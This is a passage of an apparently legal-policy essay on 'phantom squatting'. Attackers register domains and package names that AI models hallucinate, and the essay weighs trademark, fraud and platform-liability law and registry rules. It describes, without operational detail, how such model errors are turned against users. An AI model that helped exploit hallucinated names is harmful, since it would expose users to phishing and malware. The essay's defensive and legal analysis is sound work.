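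In the login case, the bank would almost certainly win under the UDRP. Its name is recognisable in the hallucinated domain, so the domain is confusingly similar if the bank has a trademark. A small bank might have some difficulty proving that it has one. Many American community banks have names made of common words such as "First" and "Citizens", which are weak marks if unregistered. According to WIPO's summary, panels also look closely at marks registered only with a US state, because states may grant them without examination. Netcraft found that models did worse on regional banks, so the banks whose customers face the greatest risk may also have the weakest marks.

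The attacker has no legitimate interest in the domain, since a fake login page can't create one. The page also proves bad faith, because whoever copied the bank's own page must have known of the bank. The attacker bought the domain only a month earlier, when the bank was already trading under its name. Using an AI tool to build the page would be no defence. Meuwissen, in *From AI-Generated Complaints to Hallucinated Precedents and AI-Generated Evidence*, describes a dispute over a site that GoDaddy's automatic website builder generated. The panel held the registrant responsible for the content regardless of how much of it the registrant had shaped.

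The ACPA claim is equally strong because the attacker meant to profit by diverting the bank's customers and probably gave false contact details. If the bank could identify the attacker and sue in a court with jurisdiction over them, it could recover up to $100,000. In practice, it would more likely sue the domain name itself and recover only that.

Neither procedure would have helped the consumer in time. Even if the bank had filed a UDRP complaint on the day the attacker bought the domain, it would probably still have been pending when the consumer lost the money. Asking the registrar or hosting company to take the site down is usually quicker, but that depends on what those companies are obliged to do.

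Neither procedure would compensate the consumer. A UDRP panel can't award money, and the ACPA gives a claim only to the owner of the mark. If the bank collected $100,000, the statute would not require it to share any of that with the consumer. The word "consumer" in the statute's title refers to the people Congress hoped to protect, but the statute protects them indirectly, through trademark owners who want their domains back.

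### Whether following a model's prediction is bad faith

Suppose somebody asks a model for a bank's login page, finds that the address in the answer is unregistered, and registers it without yet putting up a website. Neither the UDRP nor the ACPA mentions addresses predicted by a model, so the question is what the registrant's method shows about their knowledge and purpose.

If a registrant found a domain containing a bank's trademark by asking a model about the bank, a record of the question and answer would be strong evidence of bad faith. Someone who asked about the bank can't use the common cybersquatting defense of never having heard of the complainant. The registrant also knows that people who follow the model's answer will be customers looking for the bank, and the UDRP lists attracting users through confusion with a trademark, for commercial gain, as an example of bad faith. However,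 a plan to warn the bank would explain the same record. If the predicted domain has no connection to any trademark, a registrant who follows the prediction isn't targeting anyone whom these rules protect.

People who register predicted names in bulk already face a stricter rule. WIPO reports that panels expect anyone who buys many domains at once, or chooses them with software, to check the names against trademark databases. A registrant who deliberately avoids checking is responsible for the abusive registrations that result, even if they had no particular brand in mind. Panels developed this rule for domain investors, but it applies equally to someone who registers a long list of addresses collected from a chatbot. A match in the database doesn't by itself make a registration abusive, because the same word can be one company's trademark and an ordinary word elsewhere.

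In at least one WIPO case, which Meuwissen summarises, the registrant of a domain made up of the words "American Airlines Group" said that ChatGPT had suggested it for a group trip. The panel found this hard to believe, and added that a chatbot's suggestion gives nobody rights in the resulting domain, particularly when the name implies a connection with the complainant. The decision therefore rejects "the AI suggested it" as a defence, but it doesn't establish that accepting an AI's suggestion is bad faith. The case also concerned a request for a name, whereas a phantom squatter registers an address that the model presented as real.

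The bank would often find it difficult to prove that the registrant got the name from the model. It can put the same question to the model and submit the answer, as one complainant did with a ChatGPT query about the past associations of a disputed term. The panel in that case regarded the query as the kind of evidence it would expect from a complainant trying to rebut a claim of ignorance. But the model's answer to the bank would show only that the registrant could have got the name that way. Unit 42 had the same problem with the domain that an attacker registered weeks after its tests had produced it. A UDRP panel can't compel an AI company to hand over a registrant's chats. In an ACPA suit the bank can subpoena them, but this will help only if the company still has them and can work out which user is the registrant.

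### Registrants who are harder to judge

Suppose two founders ask a chatbot to name their budgeting app, like one of its suggestions, and register the matching domain, unaware that the same model also gives this address to people who ask for a small credit union's website. Confused members start writing to the founders, and the credit union complains. Under the UDRP, the founders should win if they can show that they didn't have the credit union in mind. DomainGang's *BuiltByValenti.com UDRP* reports on a builder with the surname Valenti who kept his domain against a cosmetics brand called By Valenti. His search logs showed that he didn't look up the brand until after he received its demand letter. A saved record of the naming session could be similar evidence for the founders.

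The founders also need signs of a real business. Meuwissen describes a registrant who offered two business plans but no evidence of financing, marketing or technical work. The panel thought AI had probably written most of the plans and wasn't convinced. Domain Name Wire (2026) reports a case that went the other way. The founder of a credit application started on the .io version of a name and paid about $5,000 for the .com a few months later. A company with a pending trademark application tried to take the .com from him. The panelist rejected the complaint and called it a "poster child" for reverse domain name hijacking, an abusive attempt to take a domain from its rightful holder.

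The founders' position becomes less secure once they know about the misdirected visitors. Their later conduct can't make the original registration dishonest, so a UDRP complaint should still fail. But if they began to make money from the credit union's members, for example by showing them loan advertisements, they could be liable under the ACPA for bad-faith use. A clear notice that sends members to the right address would help the founders. According to WIPO's summary, such a notice supports a registrant who already has a legitimate interest but can't excuse bad faith.

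A security researcher who registers a hallucinated bank domain to keep criminals away knows about the bank, chose the domain because of it and has no business under that name. These facts count against the researcher, and leaving the page blank does not fully protect them. Since its earliest cases, the UDRP has had a doctrine of "passive holding", under which keeping an unused domain can be bad faith. Panels consider how well known the mark is, whether the registrant answered the complaint or showed any good-faith purpose, and whether the registrant hid or gave false contact details.

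A researcher who registers openly, writes to the bank and offers to hand over the domain for free has good answers to all of these questions except the one about the mark. Asking for more than the cost of registration would badly weaken the researcher's case, because the UDRP lists registering a domain mainly to sell it to the trademark owner at a profit as evidence of bad faith. Some panels might still order a transfer, since a researcher has no obvious right to keep a bank's name, but this would do the researcher little harm because the bank would then control the domain. The researcher is safer under the ACPA, which requires an intent to profit. A security company that registers such domains to advertise its products is at greater risk of liability.

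When the registrant already held the domain, the dates that matter are when the trademark came into existence and when the registrant acquired the domain. It makes little difference when a model first produced it. In Internet Commerce Association's *Panel Rebukes “Doomed” Complaint Where Domain Predates Complainant by 12 Years*, the domain was registered in 2010 and the complainant did not exist until 2022. The panel held that a registrant can't target a business that doesn't exist yet. The association represents domain investors and welcomes the ruling, but it matches WIPO's summary. DomainGang's *MagicMen.com UDRP* describes a similar result for an amateur magician who had held a domain since 2002, more than ten years before an Australian company registered the mark. The panel also refused to treat his unused domain as passive holding, because he hadn't concealed anything or targeted the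 company.

WIPO mentions an exception for people who anticipate a trademark, for example by registering a merged company's likely name just after news of the merger. A person who asks a model what a newly announced product's website will be called, and registers the answer before the company does, could fall under this exception. Registering a domain before a model produces it does not help a fraudster if the company's name is already in use. An attacker registered the Emirati bank's false domain long before Unit 42's models produced it, but the bank was already using its name by then.

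Under the UDRP, a buyer's good faith depends on when they bought the domain. The Internet Commerce Association's *Employee's Unauthorized Domain Transfer is a "New Registration"* describes a case in which an employee transferred an employer's domain without permission. The panel treated the transfer as a new registration, so the employer could prove bad faith as of that date. If a criminal buys a lapsed or long-held domain because models recommend it as a bank's address, the earlier owner's innocence doesn't protect the criminal. American courts are divided on the equivalent question under the ACPA. In *GoPets v. Hise* (2011), one federal appeals court held that a new holder can rely on the original registration date. Others have treated a later re-registration as a new registration.

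Trademark law has the hardest time reaching domains that contain no brand. A model might invent an address made of ordinary words, say for paying a parking fine or checking a pension, and an attacker might put a convincing fake government form there. A complaint would fail at the first requirement, because the domain doesn't resemble any mark. Panels sometimes look at a site's content to confirm that its domain targets a mark, but the domain itself must still resemble one. Descriptive names pose a milder version of this problem. In one case reported by Hogan Lovells, the seller of a kit for a skin condition failed to obtain a rival's domain that described the product, and the panel accepted that the rival was using the words in their ordinary sense.

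The attacker may still infringe a trademark by copying a bank's or agency's logo onto the page, and the logo's owner can sue or ask the hosting company to remove it. But an owner who sues has to bring an ordinary infringement claim, without the UDRP's short procedure or the ACPA's statutory damages.

### Why package names mostly fall outside

The UDRP and the ACPA apply only to domain names, so they don't cover the package case. A package registry's users don't agree to the UDRP, and the ACPA defines a domain name as one that a domain registrar, domain registry or similar body assigns as part of an internet address.

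Trademark law covers any name used to sell or supply something, including software, so the owner of a mark can sue someone who publishes a package under a confusingly similar name. In the package case, no such owner exists. Trademark rights come from using a name in trade or registering it for that purpose, and nobody had used this name before the attacker did. A model's repeated mention of a name gives nobody a right in it. No court would protect the attacker's claim to the name either, because the attacker used it only for theft.

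Some hallucinated package names contain or resemble a real trademark. Lanyado's harmless test package had Hugging Face's name in it, and the company could have objected if a criminal had claimed that name. Among the names that all five of Churilov's models invented, many are one character away from a real package's name. The maintainers of those real packages may own unregistered marks even if they give the software away. In *Planetary Motion v. Techsplosion* (2001), a US appeals court held that distributing a free email program over the internet under a name was enough use to create trademark rights. But a volunteer maintainer would have to pay for a federal lawsuit against a stranger who may be impossible to find. Many package names also describe what the package does, and purely descriptive names get no protection until the public associates them with one source.

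Trademark disputes about package names usually go to the package registry. In 2016 npm gave the package name "kik" to the company behind the Kik messaging app after the programmer who held it refused to give it up. He withdrew all his packages in protest, including a tiny one that thousands of other projects needed, and software builds failed around the world. In that case npm had a dispute policy and the company had a brand to protect. A purely hallucinated name has no brand owner, so no one has a reason to complain to the registry until someone discovers the malware.

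The firm that lost money through its AI agent can't bring the trademark claim itself, because the federal trademark statute protects commercial reputation and sales. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the US Supreme Court explained that, for this reason, neither consumers deceived by a seller nor a business misled by its own supplier can sue under the statute's ban on false advertising.

### Fraud and computer crime

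The victims have no claim under trademark law, but they do under general law. A person who knowingly deceives someone into handing over money or passwords commits the civil wrong of fraud, and taking money from an account is also a wrongful taking that courts will compensate. Courts' usual reluctance to award damages for pure economic loss applies to careless defendants and doesn't protect a thief. In principle, the consumer in the login case can claim $8,000 from the attacker, and the firm in the other two cases can claim $200,000.

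The same acts are also crimes. In the United States, using a false login page to steal from a bank customer is wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, or more if the fraud affects a financial institution. Distributing a package that secretly copies passwords violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The attacker would have a poor defence in arguing that the programmer ran the installation command, because the programmer agreed only to install a file converter. The Act also lets victims sue if their losses over a year reach $5,000, although courts disagree about which losses count. Registering the domain under a false identity can lengthen the sentence by up to seven years. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 cover much the same conduct.

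A researcher who publishes a placeholder package that does nothing is unlikely to break computer crime law. Publishing one that sends back information about every computer it reaches is riskier, even if the researcher means to warn the owners, because the owners didn't agree to provide that information.

Victims seldom collect, mainly because they can't find the attacker. Registrars and package registries may hold only a throwaway email address and a false name. A lawyer can ask a court to order the registrar, hosting company and banks to disclose what they know, but for an $8,000 loss this can cost more than the consumer could recover. If the attacker turns out to be abroad, the victim may need a foreign court to enforce the judgment. By then the attacker has usually moved the money through other people's accounts or into cryptocurrency.

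A prosecution costs the victim nothing, and US courts must order people convicted of fraud to repay their victims. But police have to choose among many small cases, and a convicted attacker may have spent the money. Victims often have the best chance of recovering their money if they call the bank within hours, while it can still stop or recall the transfer. In the package case, the firm might not notice the theft until it was too late for that.

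## What registries and registrars owe

In the login case, a registrar sold the attacker the domain, and in the package case, a registry gave the attacker the package name for free. Neither meant any harm, but victims can easily find them, and either could have refused the name.

The law could require registries and registrars to screen names before giving them out, or it could let them give out names automatically and require them to act when somebody reports a problem. Lawmakers and courts have mostly refused to require screening, but many accept some duty to act on reports. The registrar and the registry in the invented cases had received no complaint, so only a duty to screen would make them liable. Existing rules barely cover the case where a researcher warns a registry about a hallucinated name that nobody has claimed yet.

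### Registrars and American trademark law

The 1999 law that created the ACPA also protects registrars and domain registries from damages under federal trademark law for registering or maintaining a customer's domain, unless they had a "bad faith intent to profit" of their own.

This rule grew out of a dispute over the trademark "Skunk Works", the name of Lockheed Martin's aircraft design laboratory. Third parties had registered a dozen domains that resembled it. Lockheed asked Network Solutions, then the only registrar for .com, to act on notice by cancelling two of them and to screen future registrations by refusing every domain that contained the phrase or a variation of it, but the company did neither.

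The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the registrar in *Lockheed Martin Corporation v. Network Solutions, Inc* (1999). It held that a company providing a service is liable for a customer's trademark infringement only if it directly controls and monitors the means of infringing. The judges compared Network Solutions to the Postal Service, which delivers mail to a street address without supplying the address. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal guide *Trademark*, the trial court had already found that the registrar had no duty to screen domain names. The trial court reasoned that infringement happens when the registrant uses the domain to sell something, not when the registrar accepts it.

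Network Solutions could block names. Its staff looked at about a tenth of applications, some because the domain contained a forbidden string such as a variation on "Olympic", "Red Cross" or "NASA". The company could easily have added one more phrase, but thousands of other trademark owners could have asked for the same.

The Malaysian oil company Petronas later brought a different claim against GoDaddy, the largest registrar, for helping a cybersquatter. A customer had used GoDaddy's forwarding service to send visitors from two domains containing Petronas's name to an adult website. A Petronas subsidiary and officials of the Malaysian and US governments complained, but GoDaddy did nothing because it did not host the site and believed that the UDRP kept registrars out of trademark disputes.

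The Ninth Circuit held in *Petroliam Nasional Berhad v. GoDaddy.com, Inc* (2013) that the ACPA does not allow claims for contributory cybersquatting, because its text does not mention people who merely help a cybersquatter. The court also reasoned that GoDaddy, with more than 50 million domains, would have had to judge each customer's intentions under the statute's nine factors. It added that a cautious registrar would suspend lawful domains whenever a trademark owner sent a plausible complaint, giving trademark owners control over domains they could not win in court. Commentators on Eric Goldman's blog agreed, in *Ninth Circuit Kills Contributory ACPA Cybersquatting Doctrine*, that registrars forced to police domain names would do so too aggressively.

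These reasons are strong when two parties both have some claim to a word. They are much weaker for a copy of a bank's login page, because its purpose is clear without a nine-factor test.

CircleID's *Domain Registrar Not Liable for Counterfeits* (2019) reports on a suit that InvenTel brought over a site selling alleged counterfeits of its product. The federal trial court found that GoDaddy had not acted in bad faith by automatically registering the domain when it had received no warning about that particular address, and that it did not have to predict which addresses people would misuse. The commentator cautions that the ruling does not imply a registrar is liable whenever somebody has warned it.

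The protection covers only registration. In a 2009 case that Finnegan's *Incontestable* (2009) summarises, a court denied it to the registrar NameCheap because the claim concerned a separate service that hid a customer's identity. Registrars that also host websites are likewise unprotected against claims about their hosting.

Under another clause of the statute, a registrar owes no damages if it voluntarily refuses or cancels a domain under a reasonable policy against names resembling other people's trademarks, even if the domain later turns out to be lawful. A registrar could therefore refuse an obvious imitation of a bank's name without much legal risk, but it would lose the sale, and the attacker could go to a competitor.

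### When a service is liable for helping an infringer

The bank in the login case could still bring an ordinary claim for contributory trademark infringement, which *Petroliam Nasional* left open. The test comes from *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), a Supreme Court case about generic drug makers whose capsules some pharmacists passed off as a branded product. A supplier is liable if it deliberately induces infringement, or if it keeps supplying someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing.

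Courts disagree about how much a service has to know before it is liable for its users' trademark infringement (Bernstein, Bannigan and colleagues, *Rethinking Contributory Trademark Infringement After Cox Communications*, 2026). In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), Tiffany showed that eBay knew counterfeits were common on its site, but the court required knowledge of particular listings or sellers, and eBay had removed the listings that Tiffany reported. Courts in cases about flea markets and shopping malls have required less. In one, the jury could blame a mall's owners for not walking past 130 booths to look for fake sunglasses after a warning that did not name the sellers.

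A registrar that has read Unit 42's report knows in general that criminals register domains that models invent. Under *Tiffany* this knowledge is not enough for liability. Under the flea market cases a bank could argue that the registrar should have looked, but inspecting 130 booths is a much smaller job than examining millions of domains. If the bank had reported the fake page and the registrar had ignored it, the bank would have a better claim under both approaches. It would still have to get past *Lockheed Martin*, which would be easiest if the registrar also hosted the page.

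The U.S. Supreme Court has since made such claims harder to win in copyright law. Sony and other music companies sued the internet provider Cox after a monitoring firm had sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections that people were using to share music illegally. The music companies pointed out that Cox had cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded them $1 billion. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, all nine justices ruled for Cox. Seven held that a service is liable only if it intended the infringement, and that knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. A claimant can prove intent only by showing that the service actively encouraged infringement or had no significant lawful use.

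Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's rule. She wrote that it would let a provider safely sell a connection to a customer who explains that another company has just cut him off for piracy. She also thought the rule defeated the purpose of the protection Congress gives to providers with a policy of cutting off repeat infringers.

*Cox* concerns copyright only, and *Inwood* remains the law for trademarks. The first rulings to apply *Cox*, reviewed in Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), were also copyright disputes. Bernstein and colleagues expect the reasoning to spread. Judges created contributory liability in both fields from the same general principles, and the Supreme Court has said that the trademark version is narrower. Under the usual reading of *Inwood*, that is no longer true. One federal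 court has already mentioned *Cox* while dismissing a trademark claim against a landlord, though it did not decide whether the new rule applied. If the reasoning does spread, a bank might have no damages claim against a registrar that ignored its reports.

A deceived consumer can't sue for contributory infringement, because that claim protects trademark owners. The closest equivalent for a victim is a claim that the service aided the attacker's fraud. Under the standard the Supreme Court set in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the service must have taken part consciously and culpably in the fraud to make it succeed. A registrar that sells a domain automatically falls far short of that standard.

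Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 would be a further obstacle to a negligence claim, because it stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others supply. In *Rigsby v. GoDaddy* (2023), an athlete's charity let its domain lapse, and a stranger bought it through GoDaddy and put a gambling site there. The Ninth Circuit applied section 230 to the state-law claims. Courts have also extended the protection to harmful software. In *Green v. America Online* (2003), a user complained of a malicious program that another user had sent, and the appeals court rejected the argument that a program is not "information". A package registry could rely on that decision in the package case. Under the usual reading, section 230 applies even after a warning, but a service that promises a particular person to remove something and then doesn't may be liable for breaking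 the promise.

### ICANN's contracts and European law

Registrars also owe duties under their contracts with ICANN. According to webhosting.today's *ICANN Meets June 8* (2026), every accredited registrar has had to publish a way to report abuse, acknowledge reports, and act on evidence of abuse since April 2024. The abuse covered is phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to a false site) and spam campaigns. Domain registries accepted matching duties in the same round of amendments, according to a briefing for the GAC, the committee of governments that advises ICANN.

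In the login case, if the bank had found the fake page a week earlier and reported it with evidence, the registrar would have had to act promptly to stop or disrupt the phishing. The registrar's contract with ICANN imposes this duty only for domains that somebody is already using for abuse, so there was nothing to report before the attacker put up the page. ICANN enforces the contract by threatening a registrar's accreditation. The contract states that it creates no obligations to outsiders, so a consumer can't sue under it, though a lawyer could cite it to show what the industry considers reasonable.

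ICANN is working on a stricter rule, under which a registrar that has confirmed one domain as malicious would have to examine others linked to the same customer (CADE Project, *GNSO Council advances DNS abuse policy work and reviews data disclosure mechanisms*). The GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for generic endings such as .com, criticised the present "one-at-a-time" approach in a report of 18 August 2026 (GNSO, 2026). That approach lets the rest of a campaign continue after a registrar deals with one reported domain. In March, CENTR's *ICANN85* (2026) reported that the working group would still have to define what triggers the check, how far it extends and which safeguards apply. The public had 40 days to comment, and the group planned to begin reviewing the comments at ICANN's meeting in Bali (CADE Project, *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*).

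Associated checks could matter for phantom squatting because attackers may register domains in batches, as happened with the two betting domains on Unit 42's watch list. If the customer had bought both from the same registrar, and the registrar had confirmed that the first was malicious, it would have had to check the second. The proposal still relies on an abuse report to start the process, so it would not help the first victim.

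Such a policy could also hurt innocent customers, for example when a criminal has taken over a web designer's account. CircleID's *Looking Ahead* calls for any such policy to include due process, meaning a clear way for registrants to challenge a suspension.

The European Union's main rule for the sector is Article 28 of the NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law. It makes member states require registries and registrars to keep accurate registration data, including the registrant's name, email address and telephone number, and to have procedures for verifying it. They must answer justified requests for the data from people with a lawful interest within 72 hours. Several countries missed the October 2024 deadline for putting this into national law. The article does not require anyone to compare a domain with a bank's name. The data could help the consumer in the login case find the attacker,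 and a criminal who has to pass an identity check may go elsewhere, but a stolen identity would defeat both purposes.

### How PyPI and npm handle names

Package registries have no equivalent of ICANN or the UDRP, so each one makes its own rules. PEP 541, which sets out the Python community's rules on package names, allows PyPI's administrators to remove empty packages that merely occupy a name. PyPI also keeps a list of names that nobody can claim, and treats spellings that differ only in capitals or punctuation as the same name.

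npm lets an organisation own a scope, a prefix that only its members can publish under, whereas PyPI has no scopes. Its security placeholders protect a name only after somebody has abused it.

In April 2026 Churilov gave PyPI's security team and Socket advance warning of the names on the list and asked which of them an outsider could register. PyPI's team answered that its prohibited list and spelling rules left 41 open, but did not say which. The list, which Churilov has since shortened, contained 109 PyPI names by the first count and 121 by a later one, so PyPI's rules had already blocked about two thirds of them. That is a good result for rules not designed for AI, but 41 open names are still plenty for an attacker.

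Socket reviewed the 18 npm names and found 12 open. Of the other six, four belonged to the scope of the organisation behind Ember, a JavaScript framework, one was already a published package, and one was a security placeholder. Socket, a private company, could not block the 12 open names. Only npm could. npm accepts reports of malicious packages, but it had no suitable channel for Churilov's report because these names had no packages under them.

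Churilov does not report that PyPI blocked the 41 names after the warning. PyPI's team may have had good reasons to wait, or may have blocked some without saying so. The team did not learn until November that Churilov had accidentally made the list public. Somebody has since claimed one name from the corrected list by publishing an empty package, 47 days after the name first appeared in print. Waiting seems to have done little harm so far, though an attacker could still use the names.

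The registries' terms of use would give a victim little help, because they offer the service as is and exclude or limit the operator's liability. A programmer who only types an installation command may never have accepted any terms. In that case the exclusion might not bind the programmer, who would also have no contract to sue on.

European law is less protective than section 230. Under the Digital Services Act (2022), a company that hosts user content is protected from liability for illegal content only while it does not know about it and, for damages claims, is also unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must remove the content quickly to stay protected. The Act forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor, but hosts must provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content, and a sufficiently precise report counts as knowledge. A registry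 that leaves a credibly reported malicious package online can therefore lose its protection, though the victim must still prove a claim under national law.

The Act probably applies to npm and PyPI as hosts. PyPI is run by a non-profit foundation, but that does not by itself exempt it, since the European Commission regulates Wikipedia, which is also non-profit, under the same law. In the package case the registry would keep its protection, because nobody had reported the hostile package. A warning about an unclaimed name would not change this, because a name with no package under it isn't illegal content. Once the attacker publishes, the registry knows only that somebody has used a name it was warned about.

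### A duty to block a name after a warning

Suppose a month before the attack in the package case, a researcher had sent the registry a list that included the hallucinated name, with records showing that several models kept producing it. No law or contract would clearly have required the registry to block the name. Whether the law should require it depends on five claims, each open to objection.

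The argument begins with control, because only the registry can close a name to everybody at once. A developer can correct its own model, but as Churilov observes, when several companies' models invent the same name, correcting one leaves the others producing it. GitHub replied to Spira's team that the risk comes from the models, which is true but doesn't address who can end it. With domains, an attacker refused by one registrar can go to another, so a warning would have to go to the domain registry, which for .com is a single company.

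The warning must also be correct and specific enough to act on. Churilov's list was specific, but 33 of the 121 PyPI names in the data behind it failed the recheck. Of those 33, 26 were import names of real packages, and three belonged to packages that already existed. Blocking all 33 would have done little harm and perhaps some good, since a programmer may well try to install a package under its import name. Removing an existing package because it is on such a list would be far worse.

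A registry could check a warning against its own records, because its server can log failed requests to install names that do not exist. Nesbitt, a software developer who took part in the conversation that produced the word "slopsquatting", points out that these logs show which missing names people want. They would be better evidence than a researcher's prompts, although they also contain typing errors and the names of companies' private packages. Nesbitt reports that people have called the logs "toxic waste", because an attacker who obtained them would have a list of the names most worth claiming. A duty that pushed registries to keep and study these logs would therefore create a new security risk.

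Supporters of a duty have to show that blocking names puts little burden on registries. A short list is plainly easy to block. PyPI has a prohibited list, npm has placeholders, and Network Solutions had forbidden strings in the 1990s. Scale is a serious objection to screening every new name, however. PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, and they are so crowded that 81 of the 104 names all five models invented are within two characters of an existing one. A filter that blocked every new name resembling an old one would block many honest programmers. A duty to act on notice avoids that problem only while notices are few. Spracklen's team collected 205,474 different hallucinated names in its 2024 tests. If anyone could oblige a registry to act by sending it a list that long, the duty to act on notice would become a duty to screen. The duty would need a threshold, such as covering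 only names that several widely used models repeat.

The burden also depends on the operator's resources. The Python Software Foundation, a non-profit, runs PyPI with a small staff and volunteers, and programmers use it for free. Someone there would have to read the reports, judge them and answer complaints from people who wanted a blocked name. npm is also free for public packages, but it belongs to GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so it could hardly claim to lack the money. A court that asks what is reasonable for each operator could expect more of npm than of PyPI.

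The hardest claim to prove is that blocking hallucinated names prevents more harm than it causes. These names often suit real software because they follow the usual naming conventions. In the six months that Churilov studied, blocking every hallucinated name would have stopped one known attack and up to 22 projects that may have been legitimate. A programmer who publishes useful code under a hallucinated name also makes the AI's answer partly true, which is safer for users than leaving the name unregistered.

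If a registry wrongly blocks an unclaimed name, a new project can pick another in a minute, while one successful attack can cost a firm $200,000. Wrongly suspending an established package would do harm much closer to that of an attack, since other software may depend on it. Limiting the registry's duty to unclaimed names, and having a person review requests to use a blocked name for real code, would avoid most of the damage. The review would also stop some attackers, who would have to explain why they want the name, although a patient attacker could submit an ordinary-looking package and add hostile code later.

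Even if all this is right, the law rarely requires one party to prevent another's crime just because it could do so easily. It is more likely to do so when the defendant controls the place where the wrong happens, as in the flea market cases. A package registry is more like a flea market than like the Postal Service in *Lockheed Martin*, because it stores the hostile file, serves it to the victim and can delete it. A registrar that only sells a domain does none of these things. But PyPI, unlike a flea market, does not charge its contributors rent. The foundation might be able to pay a single $200,000 award, but open-ended liability for every malicious upload could force it to demand identity documents or stop accepting unknown contributors, and most of the people it turned away would be harmless.

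An operator that is liable only after a warning also has a reason to make warnings hard to send. PyPI's team accepted Churilov's list and so has notice on record, while npm does not. A rule that based liability on notice alone would therefore favour npm. The Digital Services Act addresses this problem for illegal content by requiring hosts to provide a reporting channel. A duty to block names that nobody has registered yet would need the same requirement.

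## Defensive registration and reserved names

A registry can block a name so that nobody can claim it. Anyone else who wants to keep a name from an attacker has to claim it first, which is usually called defensive registration. Companies did this long before chatbots existed, by buying misspellings of their own domains. Defensive registration matters to liability because it looks so cheap. In the login case, the attacker paid perhaps $10 for the domain and the consumer lost $8,000, so the consumer's lawyer will ask why the bank or the developer didn't buy it first.

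### What a defender can do with a name

A brand owner can buy a hallucinated domain and either leave it empty or forward its visitors to the real site. Forwarding is better for a customer who has followed a wrong answer, because they still reach the real site. But it commits the brand to renewing the domain indefinitely, because customers will bookmark the address and later models may learn it as correct.

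Software projects sometimes do the same with package names. Programmers install the machine-learning library scikit-learn under that name but load it in code as sklearn, so many try to install "sklearn". The project also holds that name on PyPI. For years the sklearn package installed the real library. Since late 2023 it has stopped the installation with a message giving the right name, which corrects the mistake without letting anyone depend on the wrong name.

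The developer can find out more easily than anyone which names its model invents, but it would have trouble claiming them. It would need a bank's agreement to buy a domain containing the bank's name, because the name is the bank's trademark. On package registries, the rules against packages that only occupy a name also apply to defensive registrations. Some people reserve names anyway. Of the 25 hallucinated names claimed during Churilov's study, one holds an empty package that its publisher describes as a reservation.

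Placeholders registered by researchers such as Lanyado and Eriksen also have a less obvious drawback. They add the hallucinated name to the registry. Spracklen and three co-authors published a method in 2026 for retraining a model to stop inventing packages. As Churilov explains, the method relies on the registry to tell real names from false ones, so an attacker who registers a hallucinated name early makes it look valid. A researcher's placeholder would presumably do the same. The retrained model would keep recommending the name, and its users would depend on the defender never giving it up.

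### Tools for brand owners

The main official tool is the Trademark Clearinghouse, a database of verified trademarks. It covers only domain endings added through ICANN's programme for new ones, such as .shop, and not .com. Trademark Clearinghouse's *Fee Structure Summary* (2024) lists a price of $155 a year for recording one trademark, including up to ten domain names that match the mark.

When a new domain ending opens, only owners of recorded trademarks can register names during a "sunrise" period of at least 30 days, and only names that match their marks. For at least 90 days after that, anyone who tries to register a matching name sees a warning but can still go ahead. If they do, the owner is notified and then has to take action, according to the Trademark Clearinghouse's *FAQ*.

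The warning system is weak at matching hallucinated domains, because they typically combine the brand with an ordinary word. A trademark owner can add up to 50 such names per trademark, but only after winning a UDRP or court case about them, so an attacker must already have abused a name before it qualifies. Checking a UDRP case costs $75, and each name then costs $1 a year.

The Clearinghouse's alerts do fit the problem. After the first 90 days, trademark owners receive alerts about new registrations, which they can extend at no charge to longer names that contain their mark. A bank that knew which addresses a model invented for it could list them and learn when somebody registered one. But the alerts cover only the newer domain endings, and every fake domain whose ending Unit 42 published was under .com or .org. The Clearinghouse also rejects pending trademarks and those registered only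 with a US state, which excludes some of the regional banks for which models perform worst.

Private blocking services cover more endings. The Brand Safety Alliance's GlobalBlock stops anyone from registering a trademarked word under hundreds of endings at once. The trade news site Domain Incite reported a launch price of $5,999 a year in 2024, and 101domain's *GlobalBlock*, a reseller's product page, later listed it at $6,499. Managing IP's *GlobalBlock expands coverage to 780 extensions*, a sponsored article, includes the German and Chinese national endings in that total. Even the more expensive version, GlobalBlock+, adds only look-alike spellings. 101domain tells customers that the service can't block a trademark plus another word, so a bank could pay for it every year and still lose the domain in the login case.

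### The new endings of 2026

In 2026 ICANN took applications for new domain endings for the first time since 2012. CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* (2026) reports that ICANN confirmed 1,610 applications in November. Domain Brief's *Weniger als die Hälfte der Bewerbungen steht noch in Konkurrenz* (2026), a German newsletter article, counts 1,127 different endings among these. Brands wanting their own ending filed 333 of the applications. Gilbert + Tobin's *ICANN's new gTLD program 2026 round* estimates that evaluation, contracts and launch will take about a year and a half, so few of these endings are likely to sell names to the public before 2028. ICANN plans to choose a Clearinghouse operator for the round in the first half of 2027, and the fees may change then.

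If ICANN approves most of these endings, a company that wants just its own name under every open one will need several hundred more registrations. This makes the old practice of registering a brand everywhere look unworkable for all but the largest companies. The effect on phantom squatting will probably be small at first, because today's models were trained on no websites under the new endings and will keep inventing names under .com.

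A brand with its own top-level domain decides who may register addresses under it, so it can tell customers that every address with that ending is genuine. The application alone costs $227,000, according to ICANN's *gTLD Evaluation Fee Frequently Asked Questions*. A model trained on older text would also still invent .com addresses for the brand.

The new round also contains a precedent for caution with names that receive misdirected traffic. Many private networks use made-up endings internally, and if ICANN created one of these publicly, requests meant for the private network could go to strangers. ICANN's board decided in 2018 not to create .corp, .home or .mail for this reason. In February 2026, ICANN (2026) began looking for a contractor to run a temporary test of proposed endings for such "name collisions". Nobody tests individual domains this way, but the same reasoning applies to a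 domain that AI models keep sending people to.

### What buying the invented names would cost

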